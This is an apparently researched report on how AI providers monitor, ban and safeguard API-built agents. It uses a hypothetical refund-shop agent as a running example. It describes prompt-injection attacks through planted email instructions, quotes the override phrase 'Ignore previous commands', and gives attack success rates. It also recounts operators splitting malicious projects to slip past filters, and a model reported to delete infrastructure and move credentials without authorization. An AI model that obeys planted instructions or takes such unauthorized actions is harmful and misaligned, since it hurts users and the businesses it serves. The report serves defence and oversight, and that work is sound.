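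On its registration form, OpenAI asked builders for a roughly two-sentence description and a screen recording of under two minutes showing the product's main features. Reviewers checked whether the product followed the use case policy and met the company's safety expectations. Under the later version of the form, builders could launch as soon as they submitted it if their product complied with the rules and sent end-user IDs, which are codes OpenAI can use to identify which of a builder's customers made a request.

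A recording can show reviewers things that API traffic does not. If the shop had registered its refund agent, the video might have shown an employee approving a payment. But the shop would have chosen what to film, and it could have removed the approval screen the next day. The video also wouldn't have shown where the shop kept its payment key.

In November 2022, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications. It expected monitoring to be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for developers," according to an explanation that a developer copied into the OpenAI forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. In a statement quoted in the blog post *The company also launched a more powerful API* (2023), OpenAI also said that it had approved "the overwhelming majority" of apps and that its monitoring had improved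 significantly.

The approval rate suggests that reviewers spent most of their time on honest builders. Review may still have prevented some misuse by deterring some fraudsters from applying or leading some builders to change their products to pass.

Review also gave honest builders an answer before they launched. The builder who started the forum thread wanted to know whether an app could ask its users for their own API keys. Another participant replied that the question had come up before and still had no definitive answer. With monitoring alone, such a builder might not learn that OpenAI objects until customers depend on the product.

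### Where approval has returned

OpenAI's current usage policy requires prior approval for national security and law enforcement uses and for "model-access intermediaries" (OpenAI, *November 2026 Usage Policies update*, 2026). These intermediaries run platforms through which other people can directly access OpenAI's models.

A company doesn't need this approval just because it builds a model into its product, so the refund agent is exempt. A firm that resells access and lets its customers send any prompt they like clearly needs approval. It is less clear whether a customer-service platform needs approval if its clients can rewrite all of the model's instructions, because OpenAI doesn't define "directly access."

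Intermediaries make monitoring harder because many people's requests arrive through one account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report published in September, describes an account that looked like a single user but served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Anthropic's policy bans unauthorized resale.

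Before approving a security or law enforcement use, OpenAI considers who the partner is, what it wants to do, which safeguards it will use and what it promises about compliance. Approval applies only to that partner and that use, under any conditions OpenAI sets. Anthropic can agree on different restrictions with certain government customers.

Anthropic uses approval mainly to loosen its safeguards. Its real-time filters can block legitimate work, such as a security firm's test of a client's systems. The firm can apply to the Cyber Verification Program for adjusted safeguards, and biologists can apply to a similar Life Sciences Verification Program. Customers who don't apply can still use Claude, but with the standard filters. Anthropic says a block is not in itself evidence of a violation.

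Anthropic argues that biology needs this kind of vetting because the same technical question can come from someone developing a vaccine or someone making a virus more dangerous. After reviewing five cases of risky research, Anthropic concluded that a classifier could not allow all the beneficial work while stopping all the harmful work. It now thinks trusted-user programs are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities.

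This argument is strong when a customer's identity is a good indicator of the risk, but much weaker for everyday agents. The provider could confirm that the shop is a real business with a real address and still not know whether its refund tool has a limit.

### From a flagged request to a closed account

Suppose the refund shop is a front, and its agent writes phishing emails to collect card numbers. The provider could detect and stop it in the following way:

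1. Classifiers examine the request and the model's output. They may block the text immediately or flag it for later attention.
2. The provider links the flag to the shop's account. If the shop sends end-user IDs, the provider can also see which of the shop's users was involved.
3. Software looks for patterns across many requests and accounts. A hundred accounts that use the same instructions and internet connection may belong to one operator.
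4. Investigators examine the activity, look for related accounts and compare what they find with public evidence.
5. The provider applies a sanction. Anthropic's options are to warn customers or to throttle (slow down), limit, suspend or terminate their access.

Anthropic doesn't promise to try milder sanctions before harsher ones. If it detects signs of unauthorized resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require customers to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail.

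Closing every flagged account would punish many innocent customers. Suppose 100 of 100,000 API accounts belong to criminals, and a classifier flags 95% of those along with 1% of the honest accounts. It would flag 95 criminals and 999 honest customers, so 91% of the closures would be mistakes.

Providers can filter out accidental flags by waiting for repeated violations before they act. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, the company warns API customers based on thresholds of violating behavior across the entire account. But a security firm that tests clients' systems would routinely trigger a malware classifier, so a provider can't distinguish it from a criminal by counting flags. A person has to find out who the firm is, either during an investigation or beforehand through a verification program.

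When a provider's thresholds apply to a whole account, every user's requests count toward the same total. If 20 of a builder's 10,000 users misuse its agent, the provider can tell the builder which 20 to block, provided that requests include end-user IDs. Otherwise, the provider may have to either tolerate the misuse or restrict the whole account.

### What a provider can infer from API traffic

Monitoring works best when the harmful part of an operation is in the text itself. Much of an agent's design never appears there.

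| What the provider might want to know | What it receives | What it can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Is someone writing malware? | The request and the code | Usually yes or no, though authorized security work can look the same |
| Are the agent's users being deceived? | The instructions and messages | Often little, because the deception may be in an advertisement or on the app's screen |
| Is there a sandbox? | Screenshots, file names and command results | Occasional clues |
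| Is the credential too broad? | Records and errors that the tools return | Some of what the agent can reach, but not everything the key allows |
| Is there a refund limit? | The tool's description and past calls | A successful $5,000 refund rules out a $100 limit |
| Did a person review the action? | A value sent by the harness | Only what the builder's software reports |

A screenshot with an employee's personal email open is inconclusive evidence that the agent is running on an ordinary laptop, because an employee could also open personal email inside a virtual machine. If a lookup tool returns 5,000 customers when the agent needs one, the provider can see that the shop gave the agent too much access, but it can't see a powerful credential that the agent has never used.

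A provider could scan tool descriptions for obvious risks and warn builders automatically. It might flag any tool called "refund" that accepts an unlimited amount. This would produce many false alarms, because a careful builder enforces the limit in the harness, where it isn't visible to the model or the provider. The warning could still be useful if the builder could read it in a minute. A warning would be a poor reason to suspend anyone, especially since the usage policies don't clearly prohibit an unlimited refund tool.

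The provider can miss deliberate fraud for the same reason. Anthropic found a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play people who didn't exist. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The standing instructions looked like those of an ordinary companionship or role-playing app. The service was fraudulent because the studio advertised it as fully human and charged users to continue their conversations, but neither fact was visible in any exchange.

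Claude sometimes recognized the harm in its private reasoning, including when users disclosed serious illness or distress, but it stayed in character. Most of the studio's accounts came through proxy networks, which forward requests to hide who is making them. Anthropic says its general detection of account abuse often catches such accounts. The way the studio obtained access was therefore easier to recognize as suspicious than what its agents wrote.

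Operators can also hide a project by splitting it up. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian operator seeking surveillance tools, but Anthropic's safeguards performed less consistently when the operator divided the work into small tasks that looked like normal web development. A Russian purchasing manager used Claude and browser agents to obtain goods while evading European trade controls. Anthropic found this particularly hard to detect because each request for a price quote or a supplier's details looked ordinary.

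### Zero data retention and cloud platforms

Under a zero-retention agreement, the provider doesn't keep a customer's requests and outputs after processing them. Filters can still block text as it passes through the servers, but investigators can't read it later. In 2023, OpenAI limited API data retention to 30 days and offered some customers stricter terms.

Routine data retention lets a provider search past activity for patterns that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had harmful uses.

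In May 2026, one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for risky virus research. Investigators traced it to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform normally sent their requests through a zero-retention service, which hid the content. Its developers also used Claude outside that service, through gray-market resellers and fake accounts, where they discussed their customers. Anthropic closed the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the scientists still reached Claude through companies with zero-retention agreements.

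Anthropic now considers some data retention necessary for safe access to its models in this field. An honest builder can still have good reasons to ask for zero retention. For example, the refund agent's emails contain addresses and medical complaints, which can't be stolen from the provider if it doesn't store them. But the shop would then have to keep better logs of its own, because the provider couldn't help it reconstruct a theft.

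When a customer uses Claude through a cloud platform, Anthropic's usage policy still applies, but the cloud company typically holds the customer's account and billing details. Anthropic may therefore need that company's help to identify a customer or close an account. It would also have more trouble noticing that one operator uses Claude on two clouds. Some of Anthropic's monitoring covers only its own services. For example, it says it scans for images of child abuse on "first-party services."

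### Misuse cases from 2026

Anthropic's September report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases show that API-built agents and other custom software play a large part in misuse. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so the report can't be used to estimate how common each kind of misuse is.

| Operation | Did it use an API-built agent? | Duration or scale |
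|---|---|---|
| Fake dating apps | Yes, with access through resellers | About 2.36 million messages in two weeks |
| Attacks on European political groups | Yes, on stolen API keys | One month, with at least 14 of 42 targets breached |
| Data theft and extortion | Probably, with some agents running on a stolen API key | About three weeks on that key |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | Partly: a custom program called the API in fixed batches | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, from 29 accounts |
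| Phone surveillance in Mali | No, a subscriber used Claude to write the software | A system covering about 25 million SIM cards |

Anthropic seldom reports both when an operation began and when it was stopped, so the delay is hard to measure. In the attacks on political groups, Anthropic acted too late for many victims. The attacker had already taken membership records, donor data and a mailbox of 15,000 messages.

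Providers can detect propaganda campaigns earlier because they see the drafts before the public sees the posts. Anthropic stopped a French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites before it had built a real audience, but the sites had already published at least 8,913 articles. The network ran for at least eleven weeks, since the sites were already coordinating their stories on September 11, 2025, and the report covers disruptions from December onward.

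Some of Anthropic's cases started with tips from outside the company. Groups investigating Russian influence in Africa led Anthropic to an operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic. A warning from OpenAI about a repeat offender on OpenAI's service led Anthropic to a network in Kenya. Without these tips, Anthropic might have found the accounts much later or not at all.

Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for violating its cybersecurity rules between March 2025 and March 2026. It found them through automated safeguards and human investigation.

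OpenAI's recent reports contain less about API-built agents. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) covers OpenAI's October 8 report on two operations that used ChatGPT accounts. The Russian operation was the first that OpenAI had placed in Category 5 of a six-level scale of how far an influence operation spreads. The Russian operators mainly used the models to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them write campaign material with the models. In one report they claimed an action in May 2026, five months before OpenAI announced the bans.

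*PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two Chinese-origin operations that also used ChatGPT. OpenAI placed one of them, which criticized American tariffs and technology policy, in Category 1, the lowest level. Neither seems to have attracted much genuine engagement.

In a larger case, people tried to extract the models' hidden reasoning, which could help them train a competing model. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the first known activity to the first week of July 2026, and the company announced on September 30 that it had disrupted the campaign. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that over 15,000 accounts were involved.

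Threat reports are a poor source of information on careless but honest builders, because investigators choose cases of deliberate abuse. A shop that accidentally paid the same refund ten times wouldn't appear in these reports, even if the provider had noticed the mistake.

### Ban counts and wrongful suspensions

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans every six months. The figures come from its *Platform Security* (2025) and from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), which it updated in January and July 2026.

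| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold in the latest period. Networks that create fake accounts in bulk may explain part of the increase, but Anthropic doesn't break the total down by cause or separate API customers from app users. The counts include accounts banned for being in unsupported countries or for breaching the terms of service, so they don't measure how many builders broke the usage policy.

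Appeals now succeed more often. Anthropic reversed 1,500 bans in the second half of 2024, or about 4% of the number of appeals. For the second half of 2025, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a post on a site for programmers, reports 1,700 reversals, or about 3%. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed 42,000, or nearly 11%.

Those 42,000 reversals are 0.4% of all the bans in that period, but the true share of mistakes is probably higher because some innocent customers never appeal. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million accounts would have been closed by mistake. That estimate is almost certainly too high, because someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal when they can open more.

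Anthropic customers appeal a ban by logging in to the banned account and filling out a form. If Anthropic has paused a whole organization because of unusual activity, a member whose own account is in good standing can request a review. API customers who think a warning is mistaken can email the company. Anthropic gives no deadline for its decisions and says replies are taking longer than normal. OpenAI also accepts appeals.

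The wait after a ban can hurt a business more than the ban. The programmers' post cites reports of companies losing access for the whole organization, and its author suspects that billing, administrator access and appeals aren't always coordinated. If the refund shop lost its account for five days, its employees would have to handle 450 emails and 100 refunds themselves, which would take 27.5 hours at three minutes each. The shop can prepare by making its harness pass cases to employees when the API stops responding, or by arranging a second provider and checking that provider's usage policy.

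A provider can also end up suspending the victim of a crime. If the shop accidentally publishes its API key and a thief uses it to attack other companies, the attack appears in the provider's records as the shop's activity. This is one reason criminals want stolen keys. The attacker who targeted European political groups scanned public software packages for exposed keys and switched between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own.

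The provider has to disable the key to stop the attack, even if it suspects the key was stolen. It could leave the rest of the account active if it can distinguish the thief's requests from the shop's. The shop's logs would help, because they show which requests its harness sent. The shop is less likely to need this evidence if it keeps the key out of the agent's sandbox and out of published code.

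### Returning after a ban

Anthropic prohibits banned customers from opening new accounts or using someone else's, but it struggles to enforce this against determined operators. The developer of the platform for life scientists regained access within days and, within weeks, was working on the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities.

Large operations keep spare accounts ready. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it had linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organization behind a group of accounts and ban all the accounts at once. It also builds detectors for an operation's habits, such as the fixed batches of headlines and stories that the Bangladeshi program requested. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI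 banned the accounts of scammers in Cambodia and also blocked new registrations.

Operators can also move to another provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some use different AI models for different parts of their work. The life-science platform automatically used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. Researchers at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, gave up on extracting hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model and switched to an older Claude model and a rival's system, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker. Providers have responded by sharing information about the operators they ban.

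Open-weight models are harder to control because anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. A builder who switches to one can keep most of the harness and no longer has an account that a provider can close. The surveillance system in Mali already ran on local models, so banning the consultant who had built it with Claude ended Claude's help with further development but left the system running.

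Many operators still prefer hosted models, even though they need stolen keys, false identities or proxy services to access them. OpenAI reported in February that China's covert online operations emphasized locally run Chinese models. But the two Chinese-origin groups it banned in June used ChatGPT to write their posts criticizing American AI and technology policy, and OpenAI couldn't determine why they chose ChatGPT.

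## Safeguards in providers' own agents and what reaches API customers

A provider can stop a criminal by closing an account, but an honest shop needs protection when its agent opens an email with planted instructions. Providers have built technical safeguards of this kind into their own agents, but only some of them come with the API.

### Protections in the providers' own agents

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in a sandbox and has to ask before it does anything outside. Users can let a second agent answer these requests in their place. As OpenAI describes it, the process has four steps:

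1. The main agent works in a sandbox where it can read files and, in one of two settings, change those in its own workspace.
2. When it needs to cross the boundary, for example to reach a blocked website, it requests approval.
3. A separate reviewer agent considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely effect of the action.
4. If the reviewer approves, the work continues. If it refuses, the main agent must find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user.

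OpenAI keeps the reviewer separate from the main agent because it optimizes the main agent to finish the task. The reviewer can't enlarge the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the requests that reach the reviewer, including blocked network connections, edits outside the permitted folders and the browser's first visit to a new site. The reviewer never examines actions the sandbox already allows, so it can't make up for overly broad permissions. When Codex wants to control an app on the user's computer, the request still goes to a person.

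OpenAI protects its browser agents differently. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a report on the product's safety tests, covers an agent that used a browser on a remote machine and a terminal with limited network access. OpenAI's later browser, Atlas, has two protective modes, which the company's head of security explained in a post that Willison (2025) quotes in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*. In logged-out mode, the agent browses without the user's accounts. In watch mode, which OpenAI's earlier browser agents already had, the agent pauses on a sensitive site if the user switches away from that tab.

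When Anthropic began testing its Chrome extension in August 2025, the extension asked for permission site by site and checked with the user before making purchases or posting. Anthropic also blocked whole categories of websites, including financial services. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the auto mode classifier determines which actions need a person's approval.

In December 2025, Google described its protections for the Gemini agent in Chrome. A second model compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can block it. This model receives a description of the action but not the web page, so untrusted text on the page can't reach it directly. Chrome also restricts which sites the agent can read and act on during a task. The user has to agree before the agent buys something, sends a message or signs in with a saved password.

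A provider can also repair its own agent quickly. In December 2025, OpenAI found a new class of prompt injection attacks on Atlas through internal testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025). OpenAI responded by training a model on such attacks and strengthening the safeguards around it. It could make both changes itself because it controlled the model and the harness.

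Many of these protections depend on the product around the model. Watch mode, for example, works because OpenAI controls the browser and can tell which tab is open. The refund agent has no browser tab to monitor, and OpenAI can't pause it when the shop's employee steps away.

### Which protections come with the API

A builder gets some safeguards automatically and has to request, write or do without others.

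| Protection | How it reaches an API customer |
|---|---|
| Claude's training to resist planted instructions | Inherent in the model |
| GPT-6 Astra's training to handle harmful agent tasks safely | Inherent in the model |
| Cybersecurity and biology filters on Claude Fable | Always on at the server |
| Anthropic's scan of computer use results for planted instructions | On unless the builder asks support to remove it |
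| Google's confirmation policies for payments, messages and other actions | On unless the builder disables them in the request |
| OpenAI's pending safety checks | Sent by the server, but effective only if the harness stops for them |
| Google's scan of screenshots for planted instructions | Off unless the builder turns it on |
| OpenAI's automatic reviewer, in its hosted agent service | Off unless the builder turns it on |
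| Safety instructions that Anthropic gives Claude in Claude.ai | Absent |
| Watch mode, blocked sites and a finished approval screen | Absent |

Safety training reaches more builders than other safeguards do, because it works in any harness that calls the model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra acts more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when someone asks an agent to help commit fraud or plan violence, and that it refuses fewer harmless requests. But a builder who stays on an older model doesn't get the newer model's training. OpenAI could replace the model behind Atlas for every user, but a shop that built a refund agent on the API has to switch to the new model itself and retest the agent.

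Anthropic uses always-on filters to sell a powerful model to the general public. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. An ordinary builder can't switch these filters off, which makes sense because they are meant to protect outsiders from the builder.

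Anthropic and Google use opposite defaults for detecting planted instructions during computer use. Anthropic scans whatever its computer use tools return. Google offers a scan with Gemini 3.5 Flash and later models, but it is off unless the builder adds a setting to the request. The first short example in Google's guide omits that setting, while the full agent loop includes it in Python and JavaScript, so whether a builder has the protection may depend on which example they copied.

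The scans also differ in how they respond. Anthropic's steers Claude to check with the user, while Google's blocks execution. For an agent that runs overnight with nobody to ask, Google's response is clearer because the work stops. But a prankster could then easily halt the agent by emailing the shop "Ignore previous commands." To avoid this, the shop's harness would need to pass that email to an employee and continue with the other emails.

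The companies also differ in how hard they make it to remove a protection. To turn off Anthropic's scan, a builder has to contact support, which gives Anthropic a chance to learn why. Disabling one of Google's confirmation policies takes one line of code, and nothing stops a programmer from copying that line from an agent that archives old logs into one that deletes customer records.

OpenAI demonstrates its pending safety checks with the tool that returns individual clicks and keystrokes. For GPT-6 Astra it recommends scripts, but its sample loop for them doesn't handle these checks, so developers who follow the recommendation have to write that code themselves.

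Claude.ai includes safety instructions in Claude's system prompt, the standing text that precedes a conversation. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that these instructions improved the model's handling of harmful requests compared with the API without a system prompt, both in single questions and in longer conversations. Anthropic found the same with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

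According to the security firm NeuralTrust, Anthropic recommends that builders add comparable safeguards themselves. A builder could easily miss this duty, because the refund agent's instructions seem complete once they cover delivery dates and return periods. It is also one of the easiest duties to perform, since it requires only text. However, that text would protect against a stranger's email much less than a limit in the refund tool would.

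### Tests with and without product safeguards

Providers sometimes test a model against attacks both with and without their product's safeguards. The difference in results shows how much protection a builder might lose by using the model alone.

OpenAI's January 2025 system card for Operator, an early browser agent, reported results on a set of 31 prompt injection scenarios. Planted instructions worked 62% of the time without mitigations and 23% of the time in the released version. In August 2025, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios against its Chrome extension. Its safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%.

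Anthropic ran a more informative experiment later that year with four models. Its attacking software tried and combined techniques known to be effective, and adapted over 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic measured each model alone, with the extension's original safeguards, and with a new set. Each rate comes from roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts.

| Model | Alone | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
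|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards prevented at least 80% of the attacks that succeeded against each model alone. They mattered more than the choice of model. Sonnet 4, the oldest of the four, was four times as safe with them as Opus 4.5 was without them. A builder at that time couldn't have matched the extension's protection by paying for the best model.

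The original safeguards were much less useful, especially for Opus 4.5, where they lowered the rate by only 0.4 percentage points. Anthropic got this result despite having its own security researchers and being able to watch how the product behaved, so a small company that writes its own injection filter will probably do no better.

Safeguards helped less when Claude operated a whole computer. According to figures VentureBeat reports from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts even without safeguards. The success rate differed much more between the two settings than between computer agents with and without safeguards, which suggests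 that a builder can gain more by giving an agent a narrower job than by adding a filter.

In the four-model experiment, Anthropic measured the share of individual attacks that worked. The figures for 200 attempts are cumulative, so they count an attacker as successful if even one attempt works. Comparing the 1.4% with the 57.1% therefore can't show that protection fell sharply between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

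Newer models are far better at resisting prompt injection on their own. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a digest of Anthropic's results, reports a single-attempt attack success rate of 0.43% for Claude Mythos Preview when it operated a computer, compared with 17.8% for Opus 4.6. It also reports one successful attack in 148 browser tests of Mythos Preview without safeguards. Any builder with access to such a model gets this improvement, however they write their harness.

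Opus 5 did better still. The Decoder reports that no browser attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios, and that Anthropic considers the model nearly immune in Anthropic's own software. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes in 129 would be consistent with a true success rate of about 2%. In a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8.

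The same Gray Swan test included Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share a model but have different filters. The attack success rates were 2.8% for Fable and 2.6% for Mythos. Filters for dangerous biology and cyberattacks seem to do little against planted instructions, so a builder shouldn't treat Fable's stricter safeguards as protection against a fraudulent email.

### Does the unprotected model resemble a customer's agent?

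None of these experiments tested the configuration that a builder gets with Anthropic's computer use tool. The model-only results probably overstate the danger, because Anthropic's scan is on by default. But the browser extension's lower rate isn't a safe estimate either, because the scan in the API may not match all of the extension's safeguards.

The refund agent fetches emails through the shop's own functions, so it is closer to the model alone. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 offer the best comparison because they separate attacks through connectors from attacks through function calling. A connector is a ready-made link to an outside service such as a document store, while function calling uses tools that the builder defines. NeuralTrust, which sells security products for agents, lists robustness scores for the Sol model of 1.000 for connectors and 0.910 for function calling. TechRepublic's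 *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) similarly notes that attacks worked more often through tools and outside content than through direct messages.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6, so the scores are out of date. But the weaker result was for the route that most custom agents use, so a builder who read only the perfect connector score would have been misled.

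The attackers used in tests also differ from those the shop faces. A tester's adaptive program gets 100 attempts and adjusts after each failure. Someone who emails the shop can't see the agent's reasoning, but can see whether $45 arrives and can send another email at almost no cost. A patient thief could therefore also learn a lot, but more slowly.

Tests and deployments also differ in what counts as a successful attack. In a test, an attack typically succeeds when the model takes the harmful action. In the shop, a model that proposes a refund to a stranger's card has failed, but no money moves if the harness pays only the original card. So a builder who sets strict limits might be safer with an unprotected model than a careless builder who uses every filter.

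Anthropic's comparison between Claude.ai and an API with no system prompt is flawed because every serious agent has a system prompt. The shop's agent would fall somewhere between the two conditions, depending on whether its prompt covers harmful requests.

### Hosted agent services

Providers also offer parts of the harness as paid services. A builder who uses one still designs the agent, but the provider runs the loop and often the machine too.

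OpenAI's Agents API gives builders the harness from Codex. OpenAI manages sessions, coordinates the work, summarizes earlier steps when the input grows too long and recovers from interruptions. OpenAI says its hosted sandbox uses the same infrastructure as Codex and ChatGPT. Builders can also let the agent use a browser hosted by OpenAI.

Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes a similar service that runs commands, edits files and searches the web. It can start an agent on a schedule, and the builder's application can interrupt a running agent. The service is in beta, and Anthropic enables it for all API accounts by default. Help Net Security's *Claude Managed Agents bring execution and control to AI agent workflows* gives a price of $0.08 per hour of active running time, on top of the model's usual charges. If the refund agent spent one minute on each of its 90 daily emails,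 this hourly charge would come to 12 cents a day.

| Task | OpenAI's Agents API | Claude Managed Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Running the loop | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Isolating the machine | OpenAI, unless the builder supplies the machine | Anthropic, unless the builder supplies the machine |
| Operating a graphical browser | OpenAI can host it | Computer use tool not available |
| Choosing which sites the agent may reach | Builder | Builder |
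| Choosing tools and instructions | Builder | Builder |
| Setting refund limits | Builder | Builder |
| Storing session records | OpenAI, with no zero-retention option | Anthropic, with no zero-retention option |

The technical duties that return to the provider are the ones that vary least between customers. A hospital and a kettle shop both need a sandbox that keeps one session's files away from another's. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* argues that maintaining a harness is a burden for most organizations and doesn't make their products distinctive. Anthropic updates the hosted harness as its models change. It can fix a flaw there once for all its customers, much as OpenAI did with Atlas, whereas a flaw in sample code remains in every copy that builders have made.

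The provider also learns more about the agent than it would from ordinary API traffic, because it runs the sandbox, knows the network rules and stores the event history. It could use that information to warn builders whose agents have unrestricted network access, which is still OpenAI's default.

OpenAI does let a company save network rules in a template that individual sessions can't loosen. The shop's owner could allow connections only to the order database and the courier's website, and a programmer couldn't then give one session access to the whole internet. The agent could still misuse its access to either one.

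Both providers let builders use their own machines, which some need, perhaps because their files can't leave the company's network. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced the option as a public beta. OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes a small program that the builder runs on a machine of their choice, which "can be a laptop," to carry out the hosted harness's commands. The builder is then responsible again for isolating the agent, and is warned to separate users because agents that share a machine can reach the same files and credentials.

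This arrangement also supports Codex's automatic reviewer, but a builder who accepts the default gets the provider's harness without it. To use the reviewer, the builder has to turn it on and run the program in a container that lets Codex create its own sandbox. The reviewer then starts from restricted network access and permission to write only in the workspace.

How a builder connects a tool determines where the refund limit must be enforced. If the shop supplies refunds as a function, its own code receives each call, as OpenAI explains, and can apply the $1,500 daily cap before paying. But the hosted harness can also call tools directly on a remote server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to tools. If a payment company offered refunds that way, the shop's code would never receive the call. The payment company would have to enforce the cap,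 or the shop would have to require approval for the tool.

OpenAI's software kit for building agents supports such approvals. In OpenAI's example, an agent tries to use a tool that cancels an order, and the run pauses until someone accepts or rejects the call. The builder has to mark each sensitive tool. The kit also includes guardrails, which check the input or output, and a builder can run one in parallel with the agent to save time. The agent may then start work before the check finds a problem, so OpenAI recommends making the agent wait for the check when starting early would be too costly or risky.

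Hosting also creates some new duties. Pluto Security found that Anthropic's service isolates agents with gVisor but lets a single API key reach all agents, sessions and event logs in a workspace, and that builders couldn't limit a key to one agent. If the shop ran a marketing agent in the same workspace, anyone who stole that agent's key could read the refund agent's logs, including customers' medical complaints. To prevent this, the shop would need to put the two agents in separate workspaces.

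Neither hosted service offers zero data retention, because both store the state of a session between steps. OpenAI doesn't offer it even if the builder supplies the machine. A clinic with strict privacy duties may therefore have to run its own harness and do all the security work that the hosted service would have done.

### Limits of engineered safeguards

Attackers who keep trying can often succeed even when a single attack rarely works. The Decoder reported that in an earlier Gray Swan test, the first strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. The success rate rose to 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would almost always succeed. The observed 63% suggests that some targets withstand any number of attempts, while others fail fairly soon.

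Anthropic acknowledged that even a 1% attack success rate leaves a meaningful risk and that no browser agent is immune. At that rate, 500 malicious emails would lead to about five successful attacks. Opus 5's better results reduce the expected number, but a builder still has to decide how much harm one successful attack may be allowed to do.

False alarms limit how strict a general filter can be. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it routed queries on some sensitive topics to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it tuned the safeguards conservatively and expected them to trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. The rate differs greatly between customers. Emails about cracked kettles should hardly ever trigger a cybersecurity filter, but a firm that tests clients' networks could trigger it often.

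A safety filter's false alarm can do more damage in an agent than in a chat. A chat user can rephrase a refused question, but a filter may stop an agent halfway through a task, when it has paid a refund and the customer is still waiting for a reply. The harness needs to record completed actions so that a second run doesn't pay the refund again.

People also remove safeguards that interrupt them. Most Claude Code users had turned off at least some permission prompts, and OpenAI developed its automatic reviewer partly because constant requests for approval make agents less productive. A better filter can help if it interrupts users less often. Providers can prevent customers from turning off other protections, as Anthropic does with Fable's filters, but only when almost no legitimate customer needs an exception.

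An injection filter also doesn't help when the model causes harm without any outside instruction. NeuralTrust reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorized actions more often than GPT-5.5, including deleting infrastructure and moving credentials. OpenAI attributed this to the model's greater persistence. A more persistent agent may look for a way around an error message. A credential with narrow permissions would stop it, whatever the reason for the attempt.

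General safeguards can't apply rules they haven't been given. Google's policy on financial transactions can trigger a confirmation request for a $45 refund because money is about to move, but it has no record of which card paid for the purchase, so it would trigger the same request for a correct refund and a fraudulent one. If a shop accepts returns for 30 days and its agent refunds a customer on day 31, general safeguards would find no attack in the customer's email and nothing unusual in the payment. Only software with the order date and the shop's return rule can catch the mistake.

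## What builders do in practice and what has gone wrong

Most builders keep their code private, so nobody can simply count how many write such checks. The largest direct study is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API.

### Safeguards in Anthropic's API traffic

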